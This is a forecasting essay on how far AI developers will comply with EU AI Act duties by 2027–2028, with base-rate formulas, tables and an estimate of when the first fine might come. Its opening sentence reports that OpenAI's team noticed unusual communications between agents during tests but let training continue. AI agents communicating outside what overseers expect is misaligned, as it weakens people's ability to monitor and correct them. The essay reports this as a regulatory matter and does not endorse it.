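Commercial pressure makes such changes more likely, since a careful evaluation can delay a release by weeks. Inside IT reports that Virkkunen told interviewers competition was fierce and there was a clear danger of companies releasing products they had not tested enough. According to 虎嗅网, outside experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications between agents during tests in May but allowed the training run to continue.

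Finally, violations of these duties can stay hidden for years, as unreported data breaches can under the GDPR. Staff can alert the AI Office confidentially, but someone who skipped a test is unlikely to report it. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of compliance here than it is for the training-data summary.

A small group of well-staffed companies in touch with the regulator will nearly always produce the required document. Vague standards, movable thresholds and commercial pressure mostly affect whether that document describes adequate work. A forecaster should therefore estimate formal compliance with the frontier-risk duties at close to the DSA's publication rates, but has little reason to estimate substantive compliance above the platform range.

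### Can paperwork take the place of safety work?

A more serious worry is that companies will satisfy the law with frameworks and reports without reducing the risk. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes a similar process among US employers, who responded to vague civil rights laws by creating anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures. Judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. According to the Commission's preliminary findings under the DSA, something similar happened at Meta, which produced four yearly risk reports while its scam problem hardly changed.

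AI developers have even more room for it than platforms do, because nobody can count the disasters that a better evaluation would have prevented, as a platform's critics can count scam advertisements. A long report also takes up the time of safety staff who could be testing the model.

A written commitment gives other people something to check. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific breach because the company had published a specific policy. The Commission fined Temu and AliExpress partly by comparing their risk assessments with what was on sale. Without those documents, the Commission would have had to prove what each company knew and planned. Under the AI Act, a company also risks a fine if it gives the Commission false information, so writing an overly favorable report is risky if the AI Office might test the model.

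Frameworks sometimes also change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and usage safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold in the company's policy. Anthropic had just narrowed part of that policy, but following it still cost money and meant blocking some requests.

This reply is convincing only where somebody compares the document with the company's conduct. Useful evidence would be that a company delayed a release because of a test result or added a safeguard after a near miss. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they changed after the summer's incidents. Their answers will be better evidence of substantive compliance than the existence of their frameworks, but forecasters can use them only if the Commission or the companies publish them.

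## A worked forecast, duty by duty

The formula that described the UK cookie campaign can also give a first forecast for each duty. Its inputs are the unprompted rate (u), the share of non-compliant firms that the regulator contacts (c), and the correction rate (q).

expected compliance = u + (1 − u) × c × q

With the ICO's figures (u = 0.415, c = 1, q = 0.964), the formula gives 0.979, as before. If the regulator had contacted only half of the failing websites and 42% of those had responded, the result would have been 0.415 + 0.585 × 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.54.

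The starting rate matters much less when the regulator is effective. Raising u by ten points raises the result by 10 × (1 − c × q) points, which is 0.4 points in the UK campaign and 7.9 in the weaker version. For duties that the AI Office can't easily check, the forecast therefore depends mostly on the rate at which companies comply unprompted, which is also the hardest number to measure.

The formula assumes that companies keep complying once they start. If one in ten of the UK websites had gone back to its old banner, compliance would have been 88% instead of 98%.

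These forecasts, made in early December 2026, are for 31 December 2027. They count providers, except the forecast for incident reporting, which counts incidents. Where the Commission has already contacted companies, u is the rate reached so far, and c and q cover the remaining 13 months. Most of the inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

### Updating on the first training-data summaries

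The training-data summary is the only duty with a direct count, so it shows how to combine older evidence with new evidence. The usual method is a beta-binomial calculation. The forecaster expresses the older evidence as an imaginary sample of companies, a of which complied and b of which did not, and then adds the real counts:

new estimate = (a + number that complied) / (a + b + number checked)

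In the older record, 96% of the platforms audited under the DSA published their reports on schedule, but only 64% of US clinical trials ever had their results reported. The midpoint is 80%. Giving it the weight of ten companies makes a = 8 and b = 2. The weight is low because neither law concerned AI models.

The AI Accountability Lab's tracker lists 28 providers with at least one summary. The denominator is 37, which includes the tracker's 32 providers and five Chinese developers that the lab named in August but later left out.

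new estimate = (8 + 28) / (10 + 37) = 36 / 47 = 77%

The 90% range around this estimate is about 66% to 86%. The new counts would move a forecaster who relied only on the platform record from 96% to 80%, and one who relied only on the clinical trials from 64% to 73%. This narrows the gap between them from 32 points to seven, so the choice of reference class matters much less for this duty than for the others.

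The range is somewhat too narrow because the 37 companies did not decide independently. They read the same template, and many probably took similar legal advice. Counting each company as half an observation leaves the estimate at 77% but widens the range from about 20 percentage points to about 25.

The same calculation can show when a new group of companies is unlike the old one. Suppose researchers check ten small providers that the tracker has missed and find summaries from only three. If those ten resembled the first 37, the chance of finding three or fewer would be about 0.6%. The forecaster could pool all the companies and lower the estimate to 39 / 57, or 68%, but separate forecasts for large and small providers would be better.

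### Choosing the inputs for the published and paper duties

**Training-data summary published.** The starting rate is the 77% just calculated. The AI Office can check remotely whether a summary is missing, so c is 0.9. The estimate of q is based on the seven Chinese developers that had no summary in August, two of which had published one four months later. If the same share of those still without one published every four months, about two thirds would do so by the end of 2027. The companies that hold out longest are probably the least willing, so 0.6 is a safer value for q.

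A stricter version of the question is whether a provider has a summary for every model it offers. The tracker lists 19 providers with none missing, which is 59% of its 32 providers and 51% of the longer list. The starting rate is lower, at 45%, because several companies have yet to write the summaries for older models, which are due in August 2027. The correction rate is 0.42, the figure from noyb's letters about cookie banners, because a company counts only if it fixes every gap.

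**Summary adequate.** Grouping the lab's grades by provider gives a different result from counting summaries. Six of the 28 providers earned at least a B+ on both scales for every graded summary, and 21 earned at least a C. These are 16% and 57% of all 37 providers, and the starting rate is their midpoint, 37%.

The seven that missed the lower mark are Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Midjourney, so a rate weighted by users would be far below 57%. The Commission has so far pursued missing summaries rather than those with too little detail, so c is only 0.3. The value of q, 0.45, is close to the results of noyb's letters and the European sweep of travel websites.

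**Copyright policy.** A company that has completed the summary template, which asks about copyright notices, should have something resembling a policy. That suggests a starting rate near 75%. Writing a policy takes little work, and the Commission has asked more than 30 companies about theirs, so both c and q are high.

Companies that have a policy may not follow it. Only 35% of websites with a reject button stopped tracking visitors who clicked it, while auditors gave 73% of platforms a positive opinion, with or without comments, on the content of their moderation reports. Multiplying the lowest plausible share of companies with a policy (60%) by 35%, and the highest (85%) by 73%, gives a range of 21% to 62% for the share that have a policy and follow it, with a midpoint of 42%. The AI Office would have to test crawlers or inspect training data to find most breaches, so c falls to 0.2.

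**Documents for downstream developers.** Downstream developers are paying customers and can hardly build on a model without some documentation, so 80% seems a reasonable starting rate for the documents' existence, though no one has measured it. For quality, the lower figure is the 41% of app vendors that answered data requests acceptably in 2019, and the upper figure is again the auditors' 73%. With 60% and 95% for existence, multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a midpoint of 47%. This forecast excludes providers that qualify for the open-source exemption.

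### Choosing the inputs for the frontier-risk duties

**Safety framework published.** METR counted 12 companies with a published safety framework in December 2025. If 15 to 20 companies owe the frontier-risk duties and all 12 are among them, the starting rate is between 60% and 80%. The AI Office is in touch with the developers of the most advanced models, so c is 1. This forecast covers only published frameworks. A company can comply with the Act without publishing its framework, so the share that has given the AI Office some kind of framework is probably higher.

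**Serious incidents reported on time.** The correction term is zero here because a regulator can make a company file a late report but cannot make the report on time. Lateness made a large difference in the clinical-trial record, where 41% of results were reported on time and 64% eventually. In the study of requests for personal data, 63% of organisations replied in time. OpenAI reported one or two of its three known incidents, but may not have been required to report all three. A starting rate of 50% fits this evidence, but so would 30% or 70%.

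The estimate for **adequate evaluation and security** is 45%. The platform record gave a range of 30% to 68%, and the estimate should be a little below the middle because auditors were generous and a company has to do both evaluation and security well. The estimate has no correction term because the platform range already includes the effect of supervision.

Formal cases would add little by the end of 2027. According to its list of DSA enforcement steps, the European Commission accepted X's repair plan 31 months after opening the case, and Temu's after 24 months. At that speed, a case opened in January 2027 would produce an accepted plan in 2029, or around the end of 2028 at the earliest.

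### The forecasts for the end of 2027

The two ends of each range in the table come from putting all three low inputs, then all three high ones, into the formula. That would make the ranges too wide if the inputs varied independently. They probably don't, because a regulator that contacts few companies is also likely to persuade fewer of them.

Breaches would usually stay hidden for three duties: following the copyright policy, reporting incidents, and doing adequate evaluation and security work. So the ranges for these duties are ten points wider at each end. The ten points are arbitrary, but without them these forecasts would look about as certain as the rest.

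| Forecast | u | c | q | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal compliance** | | | | | |
| At least one training-data summary published | 0.77 (0.66–0.86) | 0.9 (0.7–1) | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 89% | 73–99% |
| Summary published for every model | 0.45 (0.35–0.59) | 0.9 (0.7–1) | 0.42 (0.2–0.8) | 66% | 44–92% |
| Copyright policy exists | 0.75 (0.60–0.85) | 0.9 (0.7–1) | 0.8 (0.4–0.95) | 93% | 71–99% |
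| Documents for downstream developers exist | 0.80 (0.60–0.95) | 0.5 (0.2–0.9) | 0.7 (0.4–0.95) | 87% | 63–99% |
| Safety framework published | 0.70 (0.50–0.85) | 1 (0.8–1) | 0.6 (0.3–0.95) | 88% | 62–99% |
| Serious incidents reported on time | 0.50 (0.20–0.80) | – | 0 | 50% | 10–90% |
| **Substantive compliance** | | | | | |
| Training-data summaries adequate | 0.37 (0.16–0.57) | 0.3 (0.05–0.6) | 0.45 (0.3–0.7) | 46% | 17–75% |
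| Copyright policy followed | 0.42 (0.21–0.62) | 0.2 (0.05–0.5) | 0.4 (0.2–0.7) | 47% | 12–85% |
| Documents for downstream developers adequate | 0.47 (0.25–0.69) | 0.2 (0.05–0.5) | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 52% | 26–81% |
| Evaluation and security adequate | 0.45 (0.30–0.68) | – | Already in u | 45% | 20–78% |

The estimates for the four substantive duties are close together because three of them depend on borrowed rates with wide ranges, and the midpoints of wide ranges tend to fall near 50%. No one has found that companies perform equally well on the four duties, and the ranges are more informative than the estimates.

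A reader also can't multiply the rows to find the share of providers that comply with everything. If the four substantive duties were independent, 5% of the providers subject to all of them would meet all four. If the same careful companies met every duty, the share could be as high as 45%. For safety and documentation work done by the same team, the share is probably closer to 45% than to 5%, but the summary grades are a reason not to assume this, since OpenAI and Anthropic have large safety teams and still missed the lower mark.

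### What would move each estimate most

The observations below are hypothetical. The last column shows the formula's result for each one, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Forecast | Observation | Estimate now | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one summary published | Only three of ten providers missing from the tracker have one | 89% | 85% |
| Summary for every model | Few companies add summaries for older models in August 2027, so u is 0.35 | 66% | 60% |
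| Summaries adequate | The Commission starts challenging thin summaries, so c is 0.9 | 46% | 63% |
| Copyright policy exists | The Commission discloses that only 60% of companies had one before it asked | 93% | 89% |
| Copyright policy followed | In a test with websites that refuse AI crawlers, 80% of companies with a policy stay away | 47% | 63% |
| Downstream documents exist | A check of model pages finds them for only 60% of providers | 87% | 74% |
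| Downstream documents adequate | In a random survey of developers, 80% of the documents prove sufficient | 52% | 68% |
| Safety framework published | The Commission's list of systemic-risk models names 25 companies, 12 with a framework | 88% | 79% |
| Incidents reported on time | Outsiders compile ten serious incidents, and companies had reported three on time | 50% | 36% |
| Evaluation and security adequate | The AI Office evaluates five providers and finds four adequate | 45% | 64% |

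The last two rows use the beta-binomial method again, with the present estimate counted as only four observations because so little direct evidence supports it, so ten incidents would outweigh it. For the summaries that most providers have already published, even a bad result from ten more companies changes the forecast by only four points.

A Commission decision that a summary is inadequate could raise or lower the third estimate. It would make other companies expect a challenge, which would raise c. But it could also show that the official standard is as strict as the lab's upper mark. In that case u would fall to 0.16 and the estimate would be 50%, barely above the present one.

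### When the first fine might come

This forecast covers only whether the Commission will fine a provider of a general-purpose model under Article 101. A fine of any kind under the AI Act is more likely, because national authorities can fine companies for other breaches.

The DSA record is the best guide to how long a case takes, if the forecaster counts unfinished cases properly. The European Commission had opened 16 proceedings by 6 November 2026, according to its list. Three had produced a fine, one had ended with TikTok's commitments on its Lite programme, and 12 were still open, at least in part.

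Of the four cases with an outcome, two (50%) ended in a fine within 24 months. That figure is too high because it leaves out the 12 open cases. Counting those as cases without a fine gives two of 16, or 13%, which is too low because several opened only this year. The solution is to count, for each outcome, how many cases had been open at least that long without an earlier outcome.

| Months after opening | Cases observed that long | Outcome | Chance of a fine by then |
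|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 15 | TikTok settled | 0% |
| 19 | 7 | Temu fined | 13% |
| 24 | 6 | X fined | 27% |
| 28 | 4 | AliExpress fined | 43% |

The first settlement leaves 14 of 15 cases, or 93%, unresolved. At 19 months, one of seven remaining cases ended in a fine, which adds 93% × 1/7 = 13% to the estimated share fined and leaves 80% unresolved. The fine at 24 months adds 80% × 1/6 = 13%, and the one at 28 months adds 67% × 1/4 = 17%. Open cases are counted up to 5 December 2026. There are only three fines, so each increase depends on a single company.

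A forecast also has to include the time before a case opens. On the Commission's list, 23 services had received at least one information request. Nine of them (39%) faced proceedings within a year of their first request, and 12 in total had by November 2026. For those 12, the wait ranged from two months for X to 33 months for Booking.com, with a median of nine months. The rate per request looks much lower, because one service often receives several requests. Kroet reported that the Commission sent some 100 requests in 2024 and opened nine proceedings.

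Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would come four to five months after the AI Office's first requests, about the same wait as for TikTok, AliExpress and Temu.

**By the end of 2028.** Suppose there is an 80% chance that the Commission opens these two cases by January 2027. By the end of 2028 they would have been running for about 23 months, and judging by the DSA record, the chance of a fine in that time is between 13% and 27%. If we use 20%, each case has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance of ending in a fine by the deadline. Suppose also that the Commission opens three more cases around the middle of 2027. No DSA case has ended in a fine within 18 months, but Temu's came close, so we give each of the three a 5% chance.

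chance of at least one fine = 1 − 0.84² × 0.95³ = 40%

That assumes the cases are independent, but the first two may both depend on whether the Act covers a model in testing, and the same Commission leadership would decide both. If those two succeeded or failed together and the later cases added nothing, the chance would be 16%. A reasonable estimate is 30%. Using 13% or 27% in place of 20% widens the range to 10% to 47%.

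The DSA's timetable offers a rough check. Its first fine came 26 months after the first information request, and the same interval from August 2026 ends in October 2028, which leaves little room for delay. The Commission had opened 12 DSA cases by the time of the first fine, more than it is likely to have open under the AI Act, which is a reason to keep the forecast below 50%.

**By the end of 2027.** Twelve DSA cases opened more than a year ago, and none ended in a fine within its first year. Zero out of 12 does not mean that a fast fine is impossible. A common rule for such records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

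chance per case = (0 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 7%

Multiplying this by the 80% chance that a case opens in time gives 6%. Two independent cases would raise it to 11%. But the rule starts from even odds, which overstates the chance of an early fine, so the true figure could easily be 3%. The forecast is therefore 6%, with a range of 3% to 11%. The quickest fine would be for a false or missing answer to an information request, since the Commission would not have to prove that a company's safety work was poor.

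Politics could change both numbers. The Democrats have won both chambers of the US Congress, and according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, Brussels hopes that a weakened Donald Trump will make a global AI agreement more likely. Less pressure from Washington might make the Commission readier to fine an American company, but it might also prefer not to upset the negotiations.

Preliminary findings would be the clearest signal of a coming fine. The three DSA fines came 10, 13 and 17 months after preliminary findings, so a fine by the end of 2027 would normally need findings by about February 2027. Companies can still settle at that stage, as TikTok did over its advertisement archive. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes a settlement on another set of findings. Three of the five resolved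 sets of findings therefore ended in a fine.

If the Commission issues findings against an AI provider by mid-2027, the forecast for the end of 2028 should therefore rise from 30% to about 60%. If it has issued none by the end of 2027, the forecast should fall to around 10%, because only Temu's case has gone from findings to a fine in under a year.

A narrower forecast gives about a 20% chance that the Commission will fine a provider by the end of 2028 specifically for breaching Article 55. The two likely cases concern safety incidents, but the Commission could also fine a provider for a missing summary or a poor reply.

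### Errors that distort these forecasts most

The most damaging mistake is to rely on one favourite comparison. For example, applying the UK cookie campaign's contact and correction rates to the evaluation and security duty would raise the forecast from 45% to 98% (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.964). A forecaster can detect this error by substituting the second-best case. If the answer moves by 50 points, the original range was far too narrow. The best fix is to run the formula with both cases and report the spread, as the update on the summaries did with platforms and clinical trials.

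Using fines to measure compliance produces a different pattern. The most likely number of fines by the end of 2027 is zero, and a forecaster who took that as evidence of compliance would put every duty near 100%. A sign of this mistake is a forecast that is the same for visible and hidden duties, or higher for the hidden ones, where breaches seldom come to light. A forecaster can also read too much into a fine. A fine in 2028 would show that one company broke the law, probably in 2026, but it would be weak evidence that compliance had fallen since.

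Double-counting is harder to notice because each piece of evidence looks new. The tracker's counts of 28 providers and 80 summaries cover the same documents. Adding the model counts (80 found out of 126) to the provider calculation would lower the estimate from 77% to 67% and shrink its range from 20 points to 12 without any new observations. News coverage causes the same problem when several outlets repeat one statement by a Commission spokesman. A forecaster who narrows a range should be able to name the new observation that justifies it.

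The last common error is to forget that the law can change, as it did for the high-risk duties. If there is a 10% chance that legislators postpone the summary duty beyond 2027, and a postponed duty counts as a miss, the 89% forecast falls to 80%. A forecast with this error has no stated probability of an amendment and no rule for handling one.

Changes already written into the law are just as easy to miss. When the summary duty extends to older models in August 2027, the share of providers with a complete set of documents could drop immediately, even if no company has removed any.
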